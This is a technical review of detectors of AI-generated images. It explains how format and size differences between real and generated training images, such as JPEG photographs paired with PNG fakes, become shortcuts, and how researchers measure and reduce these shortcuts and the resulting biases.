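# Information bottlenecks against shortcut learning in detectors of AI-generated media

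## Detectors, generative cues and shortcuts

A detector of AI-generated media is a classifier trained to estimate whether an image or recording is authentic, meaning that a camera or microphone captured it, or the output of a generator, a model that synthesises images or speech. People can no longer tell reliably by eye, and detectors that do well on benchmarks often do much worse on real-world material. One suspected cause is that authentic and generated examples in the training data differ in accidental ways, such as file compression, and detectors learn these differences instead of anything to do with generation. To make detectors discard these differences, researchers have proposed the information bottleneck, a training method that penalises a detector for every bit of information it keeps about its input.

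### Input, output and training

A detector might be tested on a phone photograph of a dog in front of a plain painted wall and on a picture of the same scene that a generator produced from a caption. It receives one image, x, at a time and returns a score between 0 and 1, which *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) defines as the predicted probability that the image is AI-generated. The label y is 0 for the photograph and 1 for the generated picture. A good detector gives the photograph a score near 0 and the generated picture a score near 1, and users usually set the threshold at 0.5.

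During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on many labelled examples. For each example, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the photograph gets a score of 0.1, the correct label had probability 0.9 and the loss is about 0.11. If it gets 0.9, the loss is about 2.3. The loss does not depend on why the score was right, so the network can lower it by relying on shortcuts.

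The usual way to train and test detectors goes back to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained an ordinary image classifier on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from a single generator, ProGAN, then tested it on ten other generators. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that learns by competing against a second network trained to tell its output from real images. Performance on unseen generators, those that contributed nothing to the training data, matters most in practice because new models keep appearing and someone checking a suspicious picture rarely knows which one made it.

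These detectors transferred well to other GANs but poorly to other kinds of generator. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested a classifier of this kind on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. It still recognised more than 99% of photographs, but it caught only 3% of the fakes from one diffusion model and 5% from another, compared with roughly 60% for two unseen GANs. It also caught only 5% of the fakes from DALL-E, a text-to-image model. They explain that the network had learned to spot only ProGAN's fingerprint, so "authentic" had become what they call a sink class, holding every image without that fingerprint. Both detectors and generators have improved since, but *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing detectors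 perform worse on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

### What generation leaves behind

A generative cue is a property of the data that the generation process causes. The best understood one comes from upsampling. Many generators start from a small array of numbers and enlarge it in stages, and each enlargement must fill the gaps between known values. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) describes the effect on the frequency spectrum, which records how strongly coarse and fine ripples contribute to an image. Filling the gaps with zeros copies the small image's spectrum into the high-frequency part of the larger image's spectrum. A filter should then remove the copies. If it removes too little, bright spots remain in the spectrum at regular positions (after two enlargements, at a quarter and three quarters of the width and height). If it removes too much, the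 image is blurry.

In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to separate photographs of faces from StyleGAN images. It reached 76% accuracy on raw pixels and 100% on frequency spectra. They also retrained StyleGAN at a lower resolution with different upsampling filters. The linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98% with the crudest filter to 84% with the smoothest, which is decent evidence that upsampling is the source of the cue. However, *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) reports a weaker grid in the spectra of images from latent diffusion and none in those from two other diffusion models. According to *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), frequency cues are getting harder to exploit as generators evolve.

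A second cue is the absence of camera noise. Manufacturing flaws make each element of a camera sensor respond slightly differently, so every photograph from a given camera carries the same faint noise pattern (*Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, 2020), along with random electronic noise. The painted wall behind the real dog therefore has grain even where it looks perfectly uniform, while the generated wall was never recorded by a sensor. *A Single Simple Patch is All You Need for AI-generated Image Detection* (Chen, Yao and Niu, 2024) describes a detector that uses this difference. It picks the plainest patch of an image, extracts the high-frequency noise and classifies only that. After training on images from one version of Stable Diffusion, it averaged 90.6% accuracy over the eight generators of the GenImage benchmark, compared with 72.1% for a standard classifier.

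*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) derives why latent diffusion models should fail to imitate grain. These models work on a compressed code z of an image x, and a decoder turns the code into pixels. A decoder that minimises squared error returns roughly the average of all the images that could have produced the code. The variance of x is the sum of the variance of that average, Var(E[x|z]), and the average variance that remains within each code, E[Var(x|z)]. Sensor noise is random and hardly fits into a code that shrinks each side of the image eightfold, so it falls in the second term, which averaging removes. The argument assumes that the code is nearly independent of the noise, which is an empirical question, but it fits the paper's measurements. In photographs where a diffusion model had repainted one region, encoding and decoding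 alone reproduced 97% of the change in the frequency spectrum of the *unedited* background.

The third cue is unnatural smoothness, which may be the same as the second, since a wall without grain looks too smooth. Zhang, Ma and Cao (2026), in *EIB-Net*, describe the pattern as "the smoother, the faker" and argue that training gives generators little guidance in skies and bare walls. They cut each image into 16 patches and trained a classifier on one patch per image. The smoothest patch did about as well as the whole image, and the most textured patch did worst. I would not rely heavily on smooth regions, because *Look Closer* (2026) reports that on faces a random patch works about as well as the simplest one, and that even the most complex patches remain quite useful.

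### Shortcuts and nuisances

Suppose that every photograph in the training set is a JPEG file and every generated picture is a PNG. JPEG compression discards detail in small square blocks and leaves faint marks at their edges, while PNG compression discards nothing. A network that labels an image "authentic" whenever it detects block marks classifies every training image correctly without learning anything about generation. It will also label an uncompressed photograph fake and a generated picture saved as a JPEG authentic.

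The block marks are a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not when the model is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved. Testing it on held-back images from the original data would not have exposed the problem, because those images follow the same pattern. Separating the intended rule from the shortcut requires data that differ systematically from the training set. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists file type, subject matter and differences in frequency content among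 the known shortcuts for detectors.

A nuisance, unlike a shortcut, is a factor that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label. Whether a dog faces left or right changes thousands of pixels, but if half the dogs in each class face left, the direction doesn't help identify the fakes. A detector can ignore the direction without performing worse, whereas ignoring a shortcut such as JPEG marks means giving up a feature that helps lower the training loss. A shortcut is correlated with the label in the training data, just as a generative cue is, so any method for removing "irrelevant" information must account for shortcuts that look relevant.

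Two other failures resemble shortcut learning but are distinct from it. Heavy compression can remove the grain that a detector depends on. Ricker and colleagues treat this as a lack of robustness, because the evidence is gone and no false evidence has replaced it. A detector that relies on the grid ProGAN leaves in its images will also miss images from a diffusion model that leaves no grid. This is a problem of coverage, because any image that does have the grid is still generated, in use as in training.

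### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory can measure how much information, if any, a cue carries about the label. The entropy of an uncertain quantity Y is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where the sum runs over its possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

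Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of A and H(A|B) is the average entropy of A that remains once B is known. Suppose a friend looks at a hidden fair coin and reports the result, but is wrong one time in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the friend reported at random, it would be 0. Mutual information is symmetric, I(A;B) = I(B;A), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

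In a training set with equal numbers of authentic and generated images, an image is equally likely to have either label, and its features provide information about which one it has. The numbers below for the dog pictures are invented but plausible. They assume that in use every image passes through a website that saves it as a high-quality JPEG without changing the grain.

| Feature | Share of training photographs | Share of generated training images | Information about the label in training | Information about the label in use |
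|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor grain on the wall | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |
| JPEG block marks | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Dog faces left | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The direction of the dog is easy to rule out from the training data alone, but the block marks are not, because they are the best of the three features on that data.

### Measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of images on the correct side of the threshold, normally 0.5. On a test set with equal numbers of authentic and generated images, guessing gives 50%, and so does answering "authentic" every time. The latter nearly happened in the diffusion tests of Ojha and colleagues, where accuracies of 51% to 52% came from recognising almost all the photographs and almost none of the fakes.

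Average precision (AP) and the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) depend on how a detector ranks images, not on a threshold. Suppose a detector gives two generated images scores of 0.95 and 0.60, and two photographs 0.70 and 0.20. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 75%, since one photograph is classified as generated. For each generated image, precision is the share of generated images among those ranked at or above it. Here it is 1/1 for the first and 2/3 for the second, and AP is their mean, 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. This holds for three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Papers often report mAP, the mean AP over several generators.

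AP depends on the proportion of fakes in the test set, although Wang and colleagues describe it as insensitive to that proportion. A random ranking has an AP equal to the proportion of fakes, so it scores 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.9 where nine images in ten are generated. Its AUC is 0.5 whatever the proportion. AP can also be well above zero for the worst possible ranking: on a large balanced set, placing every real image above every fake still gives an AP of about 0.31.

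The equal error rate (EER), common in work on synthetic speech, is the error rate at the threshold where the share of authentic recordings the detector flags equals the share of generated ones it misses. This threshold is chosen after the scores are known. A lower EER is better, and chance is 50%. A detector can have an excellent AUC or EER and still do badly at a fixed threshold of 0.5 if an unfamiliar generator shifts all the detector's scores up or down together.

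### CLIP features

Many detectors work from the output of CLIP rather than raw pixels. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar representations. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called CLIP features, with 768 or 1,024 numbers in the versions relevant here. Developers leave CLIP unchanged and train only a small classifier on these features, often a single linear layer.

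Ojha and colleagues chose this design to avoid the sink class. A network that learns its own features can rely on one generator's fingerprint, so they used features not trained for the task. With ProGAN as the only training generator, a linear layer on CLIP features was 23 percentage points more accurate than the earlier network on images from unseen diffusion and autoregressive models.

Later results are worse. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) trained the same kind of detector on 1,000 ProGAN images and 1,000 photographs. It got a mAP of 0.96 on a test set made up mostly of GAN images, but only 0.50 and 0.52 on two sets of diffusion images, which is chance. A detector trained on recent diffusion images got a mAP of 0.42 on the GAN-heavy set, and its AUC of 0.09 means it usually gave photographs higher "generated" scores than generated images. Among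 the diffusion images and their matching photographs, clean framing and clean low-light rendering went with higher "generated" scores, and a documentary look or an instant-film texture with lower ones. It is hard to say whether such polish is a generative cue or a shortcut, because professional photographers produce it too, and a user can presumably ask a generator for a messy snapshot. Using CLIP features does not determine which differences between the classes the final layer will pick up.

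### The proposal

An information bottleneck is meant to prevent shortcut learning by limiting what a detector keeps about an image. The detector bases its decision on an internal code, and training adds a penalty that grows with the information this code retains about the image. In a picture of a dog, the breed, the direction the dog faces and the colour of the wall use up bits without improving the score, so the code should drop them and keep the traces of generation, which do improve it. Zhang, Ma and Cao want their detector's code to be maximally informative about authenticity and minimally informative about the input. One advantage is that nobody has to identify the shortcuts beforehand, and Li and colleagues argue that detectors still overfit to unknown shortcuts after researchers have suppressed the known ones. The argument for the bottleneck is solid for irrelevant details but much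 weaker for shortcuts, because in the dog example the JPEG marks carry more information about the training label than the sensor grain does, and a penalty on bits alone does not lead the optimiser to drop the marks first.

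## How compression traces and image size become shortcuts

Researchers have built datasets much like the dog example, with JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six common datasets, all of which store their generated images as PNGs. In five, the photographs are JPEGs, and in the sixth they are mostly former JPEGs resaved as PNGs. Photographs also tend to come in many sizes, whereas a generator usually produces images of only one size.

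### What JPEG compression leaves behind

A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at a lower resolution, and cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. The 64 weights hold the same information as the 64 pixels. The encoder loses information when it quantises the weights, which means dividing each one by a step size from a table and rounding the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the step size, so with a step size of 10, a weight of 37 comes back as 40 and a weight of 3 comes back as 0.

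The quality factor, a setting from 1 to 100, scales the table. In libjpeg, a widely used JPEG library, the brightness steps at quality 50 are 16 for the uniform tone and 99 for the finest pattern. At quality 96 they fall to 1 and 8, so even a JPEG that looks flawless has lost its faintest fine detail.

The weights in a compressed image therefore cluster at multiples of the step sizes, a pattern that uncompressed images lack. Fine detail is also weaker because, as *FAIR* (2026) notes, compression acts as a low-pass filter. The encoder rounds each block separately, which leaves marks at the block edges that form a visible grid at low quality. These format traces are in the pixels, so converting the file to PNG preserves them.

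### GenImage and other benchmarks

GenImage pairs photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by object class, with images from eight generators. The prompts are ImageNet class names, which keeps the subjects similar, but image sizes differ by generator. Midjourney's images are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong are 512 by 512, those from GLIDE, ADM and VQDM are 256 by 256, and those from BigGAN, the only GAN, are 128 by 128. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's subset and test it on all eight.

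The photographs in GenImage are JPEGs, most of them at quality 96 and around 450 pixels on each side. The generated images are PNGs, so a program that read only the file extension would classify the dataset perfectly.

Other collections have similar flaws. Chameleon, a set of web images, was meant to be a harder test, but Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found that all 14,863 of its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. Giving all images the same format and size may not remove such shortcuts. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, used 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 StyleGAN faces, all JPEGs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The compression settings differed so much between the two classes that the file header, where a JPEG stores its quantisation tables, was enough to separate them.

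A neural network receives only the pixels, but it can recover from them much of the information in the file extension and header. JPEG compression leaves the traces described above, and preprocessing can reveal an image's original size. GenImage's baseline detector, an image classifier called ResNet-50, resizes every input to 224 by 224 pixels. This shrinks a 450-pixel photograph by half but barely changes a 256-pixel GLIDE image, so the strength of the resizing artefacts helps to tell them apart. Cropping instead of resizing can also give clues to the original size, because objects tend to look bigger in crops from larger images.

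### How Grommelt and colleagues exposed the shortcut

Grommelt and colleagues were the first to show systematically that detectors use these differences. They trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage and then compressed the test images. Accuracy fell sharply even at quality 95. The detectors now missed most of the generated images, although almost all the images they flagged were still generated. They may have learned to treat compression as a sign of authenticity, or compression may have destroyed the generative cues.

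To decide between these explanations, the researchers used uncompressed face photographs from the FFHQ dataset, which contain no generative cues for compression to destroy. The detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.5% of them correctly. That share rose to 94.8% after compression at quality 95, 98.9% at quality 90, and 100% at quality 60. Compression made the detector more likely to label a photograph authentic, which the loss of generative cues cannot explain.

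To test for a size shortcut, they compared the detectors' accuracy on ImageNet photographs of different dimensions. They used detectors trained on equally compressed images, because JPEG traces would otherwise have made almost every photograph easy to classify. The BigGAN detector failed mainly on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels, close to BigGAN's own output size, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, but this doesn't rule out a size shortcut, because most ImageNet photographs are about as large as the generated images it was trained on.

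They then removed the differences in two steps. First they kept only photographs at quality 96 and compressed an equal number of generated images to the same quality. Accuracy, averaged over all combinations of training and test generator, rose from 53.9% to 67.2% on test images compressed at quality 95 and from 50.6% to 55.1% on those compressed at quality 60. Transfer between generators improved only slightly.

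The second step also matched size. It used only the three generators with 512-pixel output, limited photographs to those with sides of 450 to 550 pixels, took equal numbers of both classes from each ImageNet category, and cropped every image to 450 pixels before shrinking it. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy over the eight test subsets rose by about 11 points. Accuracy rose slightly more with a second architecture, the transformer Swin-T.

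| Training generator | ResNet-50, original data | ResNet-50, matched data | Swin-T, original data | Swin-T, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.2% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.3% | 83.4% | 74.9% | 86.8% |
| Wukong | 71.6% | 80.9% | 73.2% | 84.8% |

The effect varied greatly between test generators. The largest gain for a single pair of training and test generators was 41 points, but detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong. Wukong's images are the same size as Stable Diffusion's, so part of the detectors' original success on Wukong probably came from the size shortcut.

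We can't tell from these results how much of the gain is due to compression, because most of it came with the second step, which changed size, cropping and class balance together. The original 72% is also puzzling, because every generator's images in GenImage are PNGs, and a detector that had learned only "JPEG means authentic" would have scored 100% on all of them. Grommelt and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that diffusion models trained on JPEGs imitate compression artefacts. Their detectors may have learned to tell real JPEG traces from one generator's imitations, which may look different from another generator's.

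### Format shortcuts in newer detectors

Many researchers now correct for the problem. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses GenImage's generated images at JPEG quality 96 before testing, and Nebioglu and colleagues save all their images with the same JPEG routine. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still pairs JPEG photographs with PNG fakes in its main experiments, but reports consistently high performance after retraining on PNGs alone.

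Detectors can still easily learn the shortcut by accident. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two large vision-language models on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset of GenImage, using crops at the original resolution, which keep JPEG traces intact. The detectors caught only 1.2% and 7.8% of generated images in JPEG format. When the researchers used shrunken whole images instead, the detectors caught 52% and 40%. The failure of the crop-trained detectors did not show up on four biased test sets that pair JPEG photographs with generated images in other formats, where their AUC stayed above 0.96. On Mirage-Test, where both classes share a format, their AUC was 0.43 and 0.38.

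Xu and colleagues also tested existing detectors with the link between format and authenticity broken. They took 300 images from each of 24 test sets and made four versions of every image: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (a newer compressed format) and a simulation of three reposts on social media. They tried all 16 combinations of one version for the real images and one for the generated images. Swapping the two versions, for example from JPEG photographs and unprocessed fakes to the reverse, should make little difference to a detector that ignores format. The swap changed the AUC of eight of the ten trained detectors by 0.06 to 0.36 on average. NPR was the worst affected, and its AUC fell to 0.13 in its worst combination. The AUCs of the other two, CuRe and SimplicityPrevails, changed by only 0.006 and 0.03 even though their developers had trained them on GenImage, so biased training data doesn't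 always produce a strongly biased detector.

The choice of real photographs can change a result just as much. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, tested DIRE, a detector that compares an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. On images from DALL-E 2, DIRE had an AUC of 0.999 when the real images were JPEGs from the COCO dataset and 0.447 when they were uncompressed photographs from the RAISE dataset. Compression is unlikely to be the only reason, since DIRE averaged 0.53 with photographs from LSUN, which are also JPEGs.

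### Measuring the direction of a bias

BIAS-ID, the framework of Ricker and colleagues, measures how a transformation such as JPEG compression moves a detector's scores. If C(x) is the score of image x, and T is the transformation at strength l, the score shift is

Δ(x) = C(T_l(x)) − C(x).

A negative shift is a move towards "authentic". The researchers average the shifts separately over photographs, giving R_l, and over generated images, giving F_l. If compression only destroys evidence, photographs should move up towards 0.5 and generated images down towards 0.5 by a similar amount, so R_l and F_l should roughly cancel. If the detector treats compression as evidence for one class, both should move in the same direction. The aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) averages the absolute sum over all strengths:

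ATS = mean over l of |R_l + F_l|.

The ATS ranges from 0 to 2. To check the measure, Ricker and colleagues trained three CLIP-based detectors on 800 photographs and 800 images from FLUX, a diffusion model. The ATS was 0.05 when they randomly compressed both classes, 1.06 when they compressed only the photographs, and 0.88 when they compressed only the generated images. The detector trained with only the photographs compressed mistakes compressed fakes for photographs, and the one trained with only the generated images compressed makes the opposite error. Yet an ordinary robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and records accuracy, gives very similar results for these two detectors.

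They then examined six published detectors on two pairs of datasets. RAISE-1k contains uncompressed photographs, and Synthbuster contains images generated from descriptions of them. The second pair, CLIC2020 and SynthCLIC, is built the same way, but its photographs may already have been compressed or resized. These are the JPEG results on the first pair, averaged over quality levels from 100 down to 10. UnivFD is the CLIP detector of Ojha and colleagues.

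| Detector | Mean shift of photographs | Mean shift of generated images | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | +0.06 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| DRCT | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| RINE | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| AIDE | −0.55 | −0.53 | 1.07 |
| SPAI | +0.10 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| B-Free | +0.05 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

AIDE, trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion images, shows why a change in accuracy can mislead about how well a detector copes with JPEG compression. Its accuracy and AUC on this pair rose under compression. The photographs' mean score fell by 0.55, and scores cannot go below 0, so the mean must have been at least 0.55 before compression. AIDE was labelling many of the uncompressed photographs as generated, and compression corrected those errors by pushing all images towards "authentic".

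ATS has its own weakness, because it assumes that a detector with no evidence returns about 0.5. A detector with a sink class, as Ojha and colleagues described, returns a score near 0 whenever it doesn't detect the fingerprint. If compression erased the fingerprint, scores for generated images would drop towards 0 while scores for photographs stayed there, and the ATS would be high even though the detector had used no false evidence. This can't explain AIDE's result, because its scores for photographs also fell, but it may contribute to SPAI's.

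Resizing also introduced bias. Enlarging images raised the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI, and shrinking them lowered those of UnivFD and SPAI. B-Free was the most stable under JPEG compression but was more sensitive to shrinking. Each of the six detectors was biased under at least one transformation.

### Training-free detectors and biased benchmarks

A training-free detector scores images with an existing model and doesn't learn from labelled examples, so it can't learn a shortcut from a detection dataset. Biased test data can still distort its results. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) audited a method that passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses and restores it, and measures how much the image changes. Generated images should change less. On 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage, JPEG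 compression at quality 50 appeared to improve detection, raising the AUC from 0.740 to 0.762, even though it damages the images.

Zhou and Wang attribute the rise to format bias. The photographs were already JPEGs, which they say is why further compression initially harmed them less than the PNG fakes. When they saved every image at quality 95 before compressing it further, the rise was half as large, from 0.749 to 0.760, and almost all of it came from BigGAN. Both rises are small for a test of 1,500 images. A version that used a different network to measure the change got worse under compression with or without the correction. The audit is therefore modest evidence about the size of the effect, but it shows that a robustness claim based on GenImage needs matched formats.

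The way image sizes are matched can change which detector does better in a comparison. On Synthbuster, Pandey compared a detector trained without any generated images with one trained on 162,000 of them. The real photographs, which come from RAISE, are much larger than most of the generated images, so he equalised the sizes in two ways. With shrunken photographs, the first detector caught 4.4 percentage points more of the fakes than the second at a 5% false-alarm rate, and with cropped photographs it caught 9.7 points fewer. Both methods can affect the result, because shrinking leaves resampling traces and cropping shows only a small part of the scene.

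### Traces in pretrained encoders

Detectors built on frozen CLIP features may also be vulnerable to format shortcuts, even though CLIP learned to match images with captions. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that a linear classifier could predict JPEG settings, resizing and the camera from the features of pretrained image encoders at well above chance. They argue that encoders learn this information because image processing and camera settings correlate with subject matter. In LAION, a huge web collection of captioned images, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so camera traces help to predict the caption.

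To test this explanation, the researchers assigned each ImageNet object class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They varied the probability that an image was compressed with its class's combination rather than a random one. The higher this probability, the better the trained network's features predicted JPEG settings. The features also became better at predicting resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not tied to the classes. This suggests that networks become sensitive to low-level traces in general, not just to the one that was useful in training.

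Compression traces and image size can also affect a detector trained without labelled fakes. Xu and colleagues scored images by whether their features lay closer to the phrase "an AI-generated image" or to "a real image". Compressed and uncompressed images were almost perfectly separable in these features. Saving the same photographs in different sizes and formats typically shifted their scores by 0.91 standard deviations.

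A classifier trained on frozen features can therefore still learn a format shortcut, though it need not rely on it much. SimplicityPrevails, a linear classifier on such features, had a small format gap. Sensitivity to compression traces can also help detection. Stojnić and colleagues found that encoders trained with a strong link between class and JPEG settings detected generated images better than the encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet, although that encoder's average accuracy was only 57%. Compression traces and many generative cues are both faint, fine-grained patterns, so an encoder that discards the traces may also lose the cues.

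### Semantic content

Subject matter and style can also be shortcuts. If a training set pairs holiday snapshots with fantasy illustrations, a detector can separate the classes by what the images depict. GenImage's shared class names reduce this risk but don't remove it. Grommelt and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION while the photographs come from ImageNet, so a detector might learn the collections' difference in style. In the phrase-based detector of Xu and colleagues, real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations higher than photographs. Topics within photographs shifted scores by at most 0.6 standard deviations.

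Content is harder to equalise than format. Anyone can pass two sets of images through the same JPEG encoder, but no comparable operation gives them the same subjects. Content is also harder to measure. BIAS-ID compares an image with a transformed copy of itself, and Ricker and colleagues exclude content because they can't easily change it without changing the rest of the image. Content is sometimes a useful clue, though. A realistic picture of a dragon is probably more likely to be AI-generated than a picture of a dog, both in training data and in use. But on a website where digital artists post their own paintings of dragons, a detector that relies on this clue could flag human work.

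## How training amplifies a bias in the data

Matching formats and sizes rarely removes every accidental difference between photographs and fakes. Even a small leftover difference can do damage, because trained models sometimes show a stronger bias than their training data, which researchers call bias amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) cites a model that labels people and actions in pictures. In its training data, the person cooking was a woman twice as often as a man, but the model predicted a woman five times as often.

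### Two measures of amplification

Researchers use the term for at least two different quantities. Leino and colleagues measure whether a classifier predicts one class too often. If h(x) is the predicted label of example x and y is the true label, both 0 or 1, then

B(h) = E[h(x) − y],

where E is the average over the population that the data come from. If half of all images are generated and a detector labels 60% of them as generated, B is 0.1. A single training set can produce a lopsided classifier by chance, so they call the bias systematic only if the average of B over many training sets differs from zero. B compares totals, so a detector that makes equally many errors in each direction has a B of 0, however many errors it makes.

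The other quantity is a gap in performance between groups, such as pictures of faces and pictures of landscapes. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, proposed comparing the gap when one model learns both groups with the gap when each group has its own model. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, turn this into three definitions. Let R₁ and R₂ be a model's errors on groups 1 and 2, f₁ and f₂ the models trained on one group each, and f the model trained on both. Then

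EDD = |E R₂(f₂) − E R₁(f₁)|,

ODD = |E R₂(f) − E R₁(f)|,

ADD = ODD / EDD.

EDD is the expected difficulty disparity, ODD is the observed difficulty disparity, and ADD is the amplification of difficulty disparity. E denotes the average over random training sets. Joint training amplifies the bias if ADD is greater than 1.

Suppose separate detectors misclassify 5% of faces and 8% of landscapes, while a joint detector misclassifies 2% and 7%. The joint detector is better on both groups, but the gap between them grows from 3 to 5 percentage points, so ADD is 1.67. The joint detector's B could still be 0, so a detector can be biased by one measure and unbiased by the other. Neither directly measures reliance on a shortcut.

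### Too many weak features

Some lopsidedness is the price of accuracy. Suppose that three quarters of all images are generated and that the features barely separate the classes. The evidence in a single image then rarely outweighs the fact that most images are generated, so the most accurate classifier labels almost everything as generated. Leino and colleagues derive the exact size of this effect for normally distributed features that are independent within each class. It depends only on the share p of the larger class and the distance D between the class means, measured in standard deviations:

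B = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.75 and D = 0.5, B is 0.24, which means that the best classifier predicts the larger class 99% of the time. Any correction would make it less accurate. With balanced classes, B is 0 for every D.

Gradient descent can add an avoidable bias even when the classes are balanced. This bias arises when the data contain a few strong features and many weak ones, and most of the weak ones point towards the same class. A weak feature is one whose values overlap heavily between the classes. The best linear classifier weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance, so a noisy feature should get a small weight. If there are too few training examples, gradient descent gives the weak features too much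 weight. One inflated weight has little effect, but when there are hundreds, random variation in the weak features pushes many examples of the other class over the threshold, and the classifier predicts the favoured class too often.

Leino and colleagues showed this on synthetic data with balanced classes, one strong feature for each class, and up to hundreds of weak features that all pointed to class 1. They trained logistic regression on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs. The bias grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data, as the inflated weights fell towards their best values. The bias appeared only when the weak features were noisy enough, and faded when they were so noisy that training gave them little weight.

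The optimiser also affects the bias. A support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, had the same bias when trained with stochastic gradient descent but very little when trained with a different algorithm. Logistic regression was still biased, though less so, when trained with another optimiser, so gradient descent is probably not the only cause.

Their best remedy ranks features by how strongly the classifier's output responds to them, keeps the strongest ones for each class and sets the other weights to zero. They search for the number of features that minimises the size of B without increasing the training error. For deep networks, they apply it to the last layer, which is a linear classifier on features that the earlier layers compute.

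| Data | Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | Logistic regression | 47.3% | 10.0% | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | Logistic regression | 47.4% | 8.0% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Colon | Logistic regression | 23.1% | 22.6% | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| Birds and frogs | Deep network | 1.8% | 0.4% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Faces labelled "attractive" | Deep network | 7.7% | 0.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |

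The gains were large on some datasets and negligible on others. A second remedy removes the least influential features of the favoured class until both classes have the same number. It usually helped less than the first and made almost no difference for the deep networks.

Some detectors may be in the range where this mechanism operates. Willi and colleagues, for example, trained a linear layer on CLIP features with only 2,000 images. But the remedy of selecting the most influential features wouldn't protect a detector from a format shortcut, because it would keep JPEG marks that almost perfectly separate the training classes, which are a strong feature.

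### When one group is easier than another

Bell and Sagun found the second kind of amplification in ordinary image classifiers. They combined two tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, into one two-class problem. The easy group contained flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group contained medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The groups were the same size, and group membership did not predict the label. A ResNet-18 network eventually classified every training image correctly, but on test images the accuracy gap between the groups was larger than when a separate network learned each one. The gap peaked after a few training steps and then declined slightly.

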